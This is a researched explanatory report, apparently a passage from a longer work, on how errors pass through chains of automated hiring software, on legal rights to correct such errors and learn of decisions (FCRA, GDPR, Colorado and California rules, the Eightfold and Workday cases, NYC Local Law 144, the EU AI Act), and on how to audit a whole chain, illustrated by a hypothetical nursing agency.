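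A summary of a file is easier to correct, because the agency controls what the model reads. It can put a note at the front of Duarte's file: "Ms Duarte gave evidence as a witness. There was no finding against her." The note gives every later run the fact that the reference letter left vague. It should also stay with the file when the agency changes models, whereas a correction to one summary would not.

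Scores create a different problem. The agency's own program subtracts 30 points for a disciplinary finding, so someone who knew that the finding was false could add them back. A program trained on past hiring has no fixed deduction. The same false entry might lower one applicant's score a lot and not affect another's, depending on the rest of the file, so the only way to find its effect is to rerun the program with all the original inputs. An agency that kept the score and discarded the inputs can't do that. Duarte can't help either, because she can't tell from her score of 48 which fact to dispute.

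### Who owes what

Four sets of rules cover most of the ground, and they place the duties on different people.

| Law | Who must act | Correcting the record | Notice of the decision | Telling others who received the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Companies that supply reports on people, and the employers and lenders that use them | Investigate disputes, then correct or delete errors | An employer must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it | Notify recent recipients if the person asks |
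| GDPR (European Union) | Any organisation that controls personal data | Correct errors without undue delay | People can contest decisions that a program made alone | Notify every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Businesses whose automated tools materially influence a decision | Correct factual errors on request | Explain the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome | None in the official summary |
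| California's automated-decision and privacy rules | Businesses that let automated tools replace human decisions | Correct on request and keep the data corrected | Describe the tool, and offer an opt-out or document an exception | Instruct contractors that hold the data |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies to *consumer reporting agencies*, companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. They must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". This duty extends to figures that a company calculates. Orrick notes that the plaintiffs in the Equifax class action relied on it after a coding error changed people's credit scores.

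Anyone can ask a consumer reporting agency for their file and dispute what is in it. The company must investigate, normally within 30 days, and delete what it can't verify. If the person asks, it must also tell employers who received the item in the past two years. The investigation may be cursory, though. In the case Orrick describes, the regulator alleged that the company merely sent the supplier an automated query and adopted the answer, ignoring other relevant information. The court dismissed that claim because the regulator had not adequately alleged substantial injury, so the ruling doesn't establish that such a check is good enough. A supplier that checks a disputed item against its own records will find the same mistake there, just as the nursing agency would confirm Duarte's 48 to any hospital that phoned.

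The FCRA's most useful rule for a rejected applicant is that an employer who plans to turn someone down because of a report must first give them a copy and a chance to dispute it. If Duarte had received the summary before the rejection email, one reply from her might have ended the matter. But the agency wrote the summary for its own use, so the rule probably doesn't apply to it. Sharing results with the hospital group brings the agency closer to being a consumer reporting agency, although the law excludes some communications by firms that find people work.

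The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more widely, because it covers anyone who controls personal data. Article 5 requires the data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected and incomplete data completed. Duarte could use the right to completion, since the sentence about her is more incomplete than false. Under Article 18, she can have the agency restrict its use of the data while it checks her complaint, which is the first of the seven steps. Article 19 covers the second step by requiring the agency to tell each recipient about the correction whether or not she asks, and to name the recipients to her on request.

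An agency that kept no log of recipients would have a weak case for claiming that notice is impossible, because the GDPR also makes an organisation responsible for showing that it complies. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who asks is generally entitled to the recipients' actual names, not just a description such as "healthcare employers".

These rules are harder to apply to scores, because a prediction is hard to call inaccurate before the outcome is known. The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, holding that a credit bureau that produces a score is making an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The ruling, which concerned Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, matters for any chain of automated systems because it puts duties on an organisation that never formally decides anything. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket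 trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that in October 2026 the country's highest civil court held that SCHUFA can't use a blanket trade secret claim to avoid explaining its scoring and must say how it weighs each type of data. The judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers and sent four cases back to Dresden. Such an explanation would tell Duarte that a disciplinary finding lowers a score by 30 points, but she would still need to see her own data to learn that it includes one.

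### Colorado and California from January 2027

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a business must tell people that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe in plain language the part the tool played. People can then request their data, have factual errors corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Businesses must keep compliance records for at least three years.

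Colorado's human review is stricter than the one in California's SB 947. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must not default to the system's output, and must consider primary evidence. For Duarte, that evidence would be the reference letter, where the error is plain. Under SB 947, by contrast, a manager may corroborate a dismissal with the data that went into it. However, Colorado requires businesses to offer the review only to the extent that is commercially reasonable, and a firm with 10,000 applicants may argue that it isn't.

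The law also has a gap for generated summaries. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts software that only summarises information for a human to review, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The nursing agency's chain would not be exempt, because a program turns the summary into a score. If a recruiter read the same summary and rejected Duarte because of the one false sentence, the agency could argue that the exemption applied, even though the harm to Duarte would be the same. That argument may depend largely on whether "involved in disciplinary proceedings" counts as an inference.

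Individuals can't sue under Colorado's new law, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so it doesn't cover a rejection in May 2026, even if the applicant complains the following spring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the law. xAI sued over the earlier law in April and may renew its request for an injunction once Colorado issues final rules. The state published draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October.

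The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a business whose technology replaces human decision-making must disclose more about the tool and either let people opt out or document why an exception applies. An employer whose recruiters make the decisions themselves may therefore have fewer obligations. The opt-out is also of little use to someone who doesn't yet know that the summary is wrong.

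The duty to correct comes from the state's existing privacy law. Under its regulations, a business that corrects someone's data must take measures to ensure that the data stays corrected. If a business did not collect the information from its original source and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough to establish that it is wrong. This would apply to a hospital whose only record is "Failed agency screening."

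### Kistler v. Eightfold

An American court is considering whether the FCRA applies to AI profiles of job applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a Californian company that makes hiring software, on 20 January 2026. Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft and PayPal.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Kistler applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025, through a web address that included Eightfold's name, and never got an interview. Bhaumik has worked in project management for more than ten years. She applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job managing a responsible-AI programme and received an automated rejection two days later.

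The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected applicants' social media profiles, location data, cookies, and internet and device activity, and combined them with the employer's data and its own. They make the allegation about their own data "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but lack first-hand knowledge. They have a firmer basis for some of the professional sources, because they cite Eightfold's privacy policy as confirming that the platform takes in data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow and infers attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes.

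Eightfold's main output is the Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The plaintiffs reconstruct it from a blog post by one of the company's engineers:

1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's CV, so that a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology firm can resemble a data scientist at an insurer.
2. The software calculates features. Some are plain, such as how far the applicant's skills overlap with the required ones. Others are predictions, including the person's future job titles and the chance that they would join such a company. It also compares the applicant with the hiring manager and with strong performers in the role.
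3. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, with known outcomes, blends the features into a score and ranks the applicants.

Eightfold describes the result as a match with one position rather than a stand-alone score for the candidate. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically look only at the top of the list.

Neither plaintiff points to a particular false statement, because neither has seen what Eightfold sent. They claim under federal law that the company supplied reports without first getting employers to certify that the employers would tell applicants, get their permission and let them dispute errors. They want to represent everyone in the United States whom the software has evaluated within the time limits for suing. The FCRA allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and a similar California law allows $10,000 or actual damages, whichever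 is greater.

The claim depends on whether a Match Score is a *consumer report*. The FCRA's definition covers any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if someone will use it to decide on credit, insurance or employment. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for coverage strengthens as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to producing assessments. On that view, a score is closer to a consumer report than a reformatted CV is, and so are the labels "team player" and "introvert", which Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists among Eightfold's outputs. Such labels would be hard to dispute, since no register or reference letter could settle whether someone is an introvert.

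The score would also have to come from a consumer reporting agency, and Eightfold denies being one. In its April motion to dismiss, which MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises, the company argued that the law does not cover software that analyses consumer-provided information for an employer's internal use. The argument has some force, since a company that makes spreadsheets doesn't become a credit bureau when a lender uses one to rank borrowers.

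The comparison fails if the software maker adds information of its own, which is why the dispute over data sources matters. In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance stating that a company scoring workers could count as a consumer reporting agency if it used public data or data from other employers, or collected data to train its scoring program. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The plaintiffs still cite it, and Epstein Becker Green points out that withdrawing guidance doesn't change the statute. Judges may still find the reasoning persuasive.

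Eightfold also disputes the facts. Its spokesman Kurt Foeller said the company does not scrape social media or web histories to build "secret dossiers", according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). He said the platform uses what candidates submit and what customers provide or authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors. The plaintiffs allege they had no such chance. Foeller's account is hard to reconcile with the privacy policy as they describe it, although customers may have authorised some of those sources. It also doesn't address the plaintiffs' claim that the model was trained on past applicants' records. In a July brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, and called the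 FCRA a lasting solution "to a different problem".

The court may also have to consider an exemption, noted in the National Law Review, for information that comes only from a company's own transactions or experiences with the person. For example, a former employer who confirms that Duarte worked on its wards for eleven years is reporting its own experience with her. Eightfold never employed the applicants it scores, so the exemption seems unlikely to apply unless the court treats the application as the transaction.

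TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators should settle the matter because a ruling for the plaintiffs would extend developers' responsibility too far. The plaintiffs had already argued that Congress had computers in mind from the start, quoting a warning in the 1970 debates that a person's life could be reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine.

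Eightfold moved the case from a state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by about the start of September and seems not to have ruled by early December. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so a ruling for the plaintiffs would not establish what data Eightfold collected. A ruling for the company would leave applicants to rely mainly on state laws such as Colorado's, which they can't enforce in court themselves.

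If the plaintiffs win, applicants would see a vendor's report before an employer rejected them because of it. But few could dispute a Match Score of 2.5 unless the vendor also showed them the data behind it.

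## Auditing the whole chain

An auditor looks for errors like those that affected Rahinah Ibrahim and Sergio Ramirez before anyone runs into them. A *component audit* tests one link on its own, while a *whole-chain audit* follows people's data through every link, from source record to decision. Component audits are far more common. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57% of measures for responsible AI dealt with the model and only 3% with the full system.

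### When every link passes

Suppose the nursing agency hires an auditor to test its three programs one at a time, and the results look good:

- The auditor compares summaries with the files, claim by claim, and finds an unsupported claim in 2% of the summaries.
- The auditor gives the extractor 1,000 specially written summaries with known answers, and it makes a mistake on 1% of them.
- The auditor recalculates scores from the fields and finds no mistakes.

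If these rates held in daily use, at most 3% of applicants would have an error on file, even if none of the errors overlapped. Errors could then change at most about 15 of 500 decisions. When the auditor takes 500 real decisions, corrects the summaries and fields by hand, and reruns the scoring program, 40 decisions change.

The component audits missed so much because of what they counted as correct. Claim-by-claim checking of the summaries doesn't catch omissions, so it passes the vague sentence about Ms Duarte's disciplinary proceedings. The extractor was tested on summaries that had one right answer each, so they contained plain statements such as "the regulator found against her in 2021". The test included no sentences like the one about Ms Duarte, although the extractor processes them every day in actual use.

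Aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues describe separate audits of how an aircraft's parts work together, under the rule that system-level faults need system-level tests. Their opening example is the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which had two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. They blame a control software update that Boeing deployed without adequate review and pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. But the aircraft was built under the strictest audit rules they discuss, so the crashes also show that such audits can fail.

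*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar problem with a hypothetical chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a response to match. Each program may have done what its makers intended, yet a passing remark ends up as a formal report, much as a witness was described as a nurse with a disciplinary finding.

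They argue that testing only the finished product shows that something went wrong but not where. They compare a chain of AI components to a soup that tastes off, where it is hard to tell which ingredient is responsible and the fault may lie in the combination.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-known legal duty to audit hiring software is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. An employer or employment agency that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members whom the tool selects, and then an impact ratio:

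$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

For tools that give scores, the auditor can compare scoring rates instead. The groups compared are sexes, racial or ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the calculation covers only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

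Unlike a component audit, a comparison of selection rates can reveal a disparity whichever link caused it. If the agency's model writes worse summaries about one ethnic group and members of that group lose jobs as a result, the group's impact ratio falls. But errors that affect groups equally don't change the ratio. If 8% of men and 8% of women lose a place because of false statements, the impact ratio for sex can still be a perfect 1.0.

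The ratio can also hide errors that affect a group the law doesn't name. Suppose 500 of the agency's 10,000 applicants were interviewed through an interpreter, and 30% of them pass, compared with 60% of everyone else. Half of the 500 belong to an ethnic category with 1,000 applicants. That category's selection rate is 52.5%, and the rate for the other 9,000 applicants is 59.2%. The impact ratio is about 0.89, above the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rough warning line. The ratio between interpreted applicants and everyone else is 0.5.

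According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer using a tool for the first time may also rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if they hired for different jobs. The agency could therefore buy a scoring program and publish an audit based on employers whose staff typed the fields by hand, which would cover none of the agency's own summaries. The law doesn't require an employer to act on bad results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The employer is responsible, not the vendor.

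An audit can satisfy a rule like this and still be an incomplete test. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites research that found this problem in audits under Local Law 144. It warns of "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to a system without achieving the standard's intended goals.

Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also called the city's hotline posing as people with complaints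 about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why so few people complain or to look for violations proactively. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants rarely know what software screened them. The department may be changing its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money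 and staff, and tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement generally.

### The steps of a whole-chain audit

An auditor of the nursing agency's chain would do seven things:

1. **List every system and handoff.** The list should include the software that transcribes phone interviews, any spreadsheet that staff use in between, the store of past rejections and the hospitals' databases. For each handoff, the auditor notes what passes across, who runs each side, which software version is in use and what happens to a blank.
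2. **Trace sampled people in both directions.** Working forwards from the applications received reveals people who dropped out along the way, perhaps because a program couldn't open their file. Working backwards from decisions reveals statements with no source, which is how California's auditors found unsupported entries in the CalGang database.
3. **Rerun decisions with verified inputs.** Staff read each sampled file and correct the summary and fields. The auditor then runs the original version of the scoring program on the corrected data and compares the decisions.
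4. **Run a seeded-error test.** The auditor puts known false statements into a test copy of the chain and counts how many reach the decision.
5. **Compare outcomes by group.** The groups should include those that the agency has reason to worry about, such as interpreted applicants, as well as those the law names.
6. **Submit a correction and see where it arrives.** The auditor asks for a correction the way an applicant would, and later checks every database that should have changed.
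7. **Report what could not be tested.** Readers need to know which links the auditor never opened, and why.

Tracing is quick if each statement has a record of its source, and otherwise slow or impossible. The list of systems also goes out of date. Neumann and Singh point out that AI agents may choose tools while they work, so two applicants can pass through different programs on the same day. The auditor would have to build the list from logs of what ran, because no diagram drawn in advance would be accurate.

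### The agency's results

The 40 changed decisions are 8% of the 500. The 95% interval runs from about 5.9% to 10.7%, so in a year with 10,000 applicants the agency probably makes between 590 and 1,070 decisions that correct inputs would have changed. Even the low end of the interval is nearly twice the 3% that the component audits allowed.

The auditor also reruns the 500 decisions with one link corrected at a time. To verify only the summaries, staff correct each summary and the extractor reads the corrected text. To verify only the extraction, staff leave each summary unchanged and make sure the extracted fields match it exactly.

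| What staff verify | Decisions repaired | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Extraction only | 9 | 31 |
| Summaries only | 28 | 12 |
| Both | 40 | 0 |

The summaries account for 70% of the repairs, so the agency should begin with them. With only 40 cases, the true share could be from about 55% to 82%, but the summaries would still come first. Correcting only the summaries would still leave 12 wrong decisions in 500, or 2.4%.

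The remaining three need both corrections. Suppose an applicant's correct score is 70. The summary leaves out a qualification, which lowers the score by 15 points, and the extractor misreads a date, which lowers it by another 12, to 43. Correcting only the summary gives 58 and correcting only the date gives 55, both below the cut-off of 60. An engineer who fixed one program and checked whether the decision changed would see no difference for this applicant, and might wrongly conclude that the fix didn't matter.

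Subtracting 28 and 9 from 40 to get three is valid only because no decision appears in both groups. Duarte's decision could have appeared in both, because either a clear summary or an extractor that entered "yes" only when a summary stated a finding against the applicant would have corrected it. If five decisions were like hers, 32 decisions would need only one of the two corrections, and the other eight would need both.

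Because a language model's output varies between runs, the auditor should also rerun the sample with nothing corrected, as a control. If six decisions change anyway, some of the 40 may be noise. The agency then has a second problem, because those six applicants' results depended on luck.

The 8% also does not measure how good the decisions are. The verified inputs go into the same scoring program, so if it gives too much weight to years of experience, both runs contain that mistake and the auditor sees no change. The auditor also misses errors in the source records.

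Breaking down the 40 changed decisions by group is more informative than comparing selection rates. Suppose 25 of the 500 applicants were interviewed through an interpreter and account for 12 of the 40. That means 48% of interpreted applicants got a wrong decision, compared with about 6% of the others. A difference in selection rates could reflect real differences in qualifications, but these decisions conflict with the applicants' own files. The auditor should also count how many of the 40 changed from rejection to acceptance and how many changed the other way, because a wrong acceptance can harm a patient.

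After these results, the agency adds a check that compares each field with the applicant's file before scoring. In a seeded-error test of the new version, the auditor plants 200 false statements in the summaries, one per file, and finds that 30 are still in the fields when the program decides. The survival rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. The new check is therefore very unlikely to stop 95% of errors, but it clearly stops more than 75%.

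Some of the 30 false statements won't change the outcome, so the auditor should also run the same files without the planted errors and count how many outcomes differ. The test can't show how often the chain makes errors, because the auditor planted all 30.

The 15% depends heavily on which errors the auditor chose to plant. Suppose 100 were wrong numbers and dates, of which four got through, and 100 were misleading sentences, of which 26 did. If four-fifths of the chain's real errors are misleading sentences, its survival rate is closer to 22%. For the same reason, the agency can't multiply its 40 wrong decisions by 15% and expect six next time. A person invents the planted errors, while the real ones are plausible sentences that a language model wrote. Rerunning another 500 decisions after a few months would measure the improvement directly.

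It also matters where the auditor plants the errors. A false statement planted in a reference letter would pass the new check, which treats the letter as the truth. The test copy must have no connection to the live chain, because a planted disciplinary finding that leaked into a hospital's database would harm a real nurse.

For the correction test, the auditor can invent an applicant, send a false result to three hospitals that have agreed to take part, and then ask the agency to correct it. A month later, the auditor checks whether the correction has reached all three databases. The Comptroller's test calls in New York were a simple version of this, and three in four were misrouted at the first step. An invented applicant costs little and puts no real person's record at risk, but staff may handle the request with unusual care if they recognise the name.

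### Getting access to other companies' systems

The agency can let an auditor examine its own files, but vendors may control the language model, the extractor and the scoring program, and each hospital controls its own database. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the audits they reviewed were internal, and that only about a quarter discussed a direct role for vendors. In one audit of pymetrics, the company behind the game-based hiring scores, the auditors examined a single product because their access was limited. The drug company AstraZeneca depended on outside partners for data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

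An American discrimination case shows how hard it can be to get such data even through a court. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large maker of recruitment software, in February 2023. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age, disability and sex. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Workday says the claims are false, its software makes no hiring decisions and it tests its products rigorously, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

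The plaintiffs asked for data from Workday's own bias tests and data on the applicants its customers had screened, both of which an auditor would also want. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not legally control its customers' data. Its standard contract makes each customer the owner of its own content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some customers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged the two sides to work it out.

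Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce and documents about its compliance as a federal contractor, because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants. Epstein Becker Green reads the order more narrowly than other law firms do and thinks it leaves facts about the tools' performance open to discovery. But the plaintiffs didn't get the test data they had asked for.

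The ruling gives companies a reason to hide what they find. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend running bias tests under lawyers' direction so that the tests stay confidential. If the nursing agency followed this advice, it could learn that 40 of 500 decisions were wrong and not tell the applicants concerned. Companies also have some reason to disclose their tests. Epstein Becker Green notes that California regulations in effect since October 2025 let agencies weigh evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence, in discrimination complaints, and that a 2026 Connecticut law lets courts consider such testing. A company that wants credit for its tests will presumably have to show them. But Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, and Beeler held that this was not enough to waive the privilege.

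The agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Epstein Becker Green advises employers to check whether a vendor will cooperate with bias audits, what data it keeps and for how long, and who pays if the results are discriminatory. A whole-chain audit also requires the right to rerun old inputs on the version that first processed them, a test copy in which to plant errors, and notice before the vendor changes the model. Small customers may not get these terms. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and could appeal only through an online form.

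### The EU AI Act

In the EU, some of this cooperation will become a legal duty. The AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, along with tools for other sensitive decisions listed in Annex III. Article 25 divides duties along the supply chain, and a 2026 EU regulation made that article more specific.

Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or component must have a written agreement. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

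Article 25(2) applies when a company takes over responsibility for a system, for example by turning an ordinary program into a high-risk one. The original provider must then give that company technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it targeted access for testing and validation. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agency that installed its chain in 2026 and did not change its design could therefore remain exempt for years.

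Article 25 also has limits. Under Article 25(2), an original provider owes no cooperation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a cautious vendor could avoid this duty by saying so in its terms. Information moves mainly from suppliers to the company that builds the high-risk system. A hospital further down the chain that receives the entry "Failed agency screening" has no right under Article 25 to find out what it means. The article would help an auditor get access to the links in the chain, but it doesn't require anyone to test them together.

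### Audits that cross company lines

Davis and colleagues searched the literature on audits across several organisations in November 2024. Of the 4,259 documents they found, 58 were relevant, and about two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. One of their own examples closely resembles the agency's chain. It is an audit of how AI-written summaries of patient records feed a program that predicts clinical risk. But in work on general-purpose AI, they found that auditors usually examined the model and its use separately, and that developers and the companies using their models rarely worked together to trace the whole supply chain.

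Few of the 58 audits tested how systems fit together. About 10% checked compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts work properly. About 9% checked completeness, meaning whether each part of a process contains everything it needs. No audit of several connected AI systems checked completeness, probably because auditors couldn't get access. In Duarte's case, completeness matters most, since her summary lacked the one word the extractor needed, "witness".

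Some proposals would help close the gap. Mökander and colleagues suggest three linked audits of the model, the application built on it and the developer's governance. Hopkins and colleagues draw the supply chain as a network and calculate how a change to a model affects the systems that depend on it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes shared identifiers and a common format for recording events, so that several companies could assemble one history of a system without breaching contracts or privacy rules. That history covers how the model was chosen, adjusted and deployed, so the agency would still need separate records for each applicant.

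Radiology offers an example of cooperation with vendors. In a 2020 account that Davis and colleagues quote, a radiologist and a data scientist sit together for hours and read every case that the AI got wrong. This method audits only one link in the chain, but it would suit the agency's 40 changed decisions, which a nurse recruiter and an engineer could read together.

Other industries already audit across companies. A medical device maker's suppliers face audits under an international standard, and a joint programme lets regulators from several countries rely on a single inspection with full access to the audited systems. Device makers have trade secrets too, so secrecy alone can't justify refusing access. AI audits are much less developed. Fewer than 5% of the 58 documents referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor.

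### Cost, privacy and divided responsibility

The rerun is the most expensive part of the audit. Reading 500 files at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, or 250 if two people check each one. The seeded-error test adds mostly computing time. The total expense is small compared with the harm from several hundred wrong decisions a year, but the agency pays for the audit while the rejected nurses bear most of that harm, so the agency may not see the audit as worthwhile.

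A smaller sample is a reasonable compromise. If eight of 100 decisions changed, the interval would run from about 4% to 15%, which is too wide to track improvement but enough to show that the component audits were wrong. A sample of that size takes 25 hours to read. Employers that share a vendor could also split the cost of testing its program, as Local Law 144 allows for bias audits. Each would still have to test its own handoffs, because a shared test can't show how one agency's summaries affect the scores.

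Privacy is a more serious objection, because a whole-chain audit brings together records that are safer apart. An auditor who traced Duarte's case would hold her reference, her score and her hospital entry. The seeded-error and correction tests can avoid most of this risk by using invented applicants, but the rerun needs real files, because invented ones are rarely as messy. Staff can read those files at the agency and send the auditor only the corrected fields, under a code number used only for the audit and then deleted.

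Comparing groups requires sensitive data such as ethnicity. New York bars auditors from guessing it, so auditors depend on what applicants choose to disclose. The EU's amended AI Act allows companies to use such data to detect bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data won't do. Companies must delete the data afterwards, and they may not pass it to other parties, which makes a joint audit harder. The agency and the hospitals could each count results for their own records and share only totals, though people in very small groups can still be identifiable from the totals.

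One objection to auditing the whole chain is that nobody owns all of it, so nobody has a duty to audit it. Engineers often see it this way, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which they took responsibility only for the parts under their direct control. The company that uses a vendor's model may also get the blame for faults it can't see or fix.

Giving the audit duty to the organisation that makes the decision solves part of this problem. The nursing agency rejects the applicants, so it should commission the audit. It could then use the results to decide whether to ask for repairs from the summary's supplier (28 decisions), the extractor's supplier (nine) or both (three). Local Law 144 already places its audit duty on the employer. Vendors should still bear some responsibility, because only they can change their software.

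American courts may hold vendors liable. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the challenged claims against Workday to continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin held that under California's anti-discrimination law a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customer is liable. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations, and because the claims concern discrimination, they would not apply to a vendor whose false statements affected everyone equally.

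The hospitals are the hardest part of the chain to audit. A hospital that turns Duarte away because of "Failed agency screening" makes its own decision, but it has no file to verify and no software to rerun. It could refuse to act on results from any agency that doesn't publish a whole-chain audit. That would put commercial pressure on the agency without a new law, if hospitals short of nurses were willing to insist on the audits.
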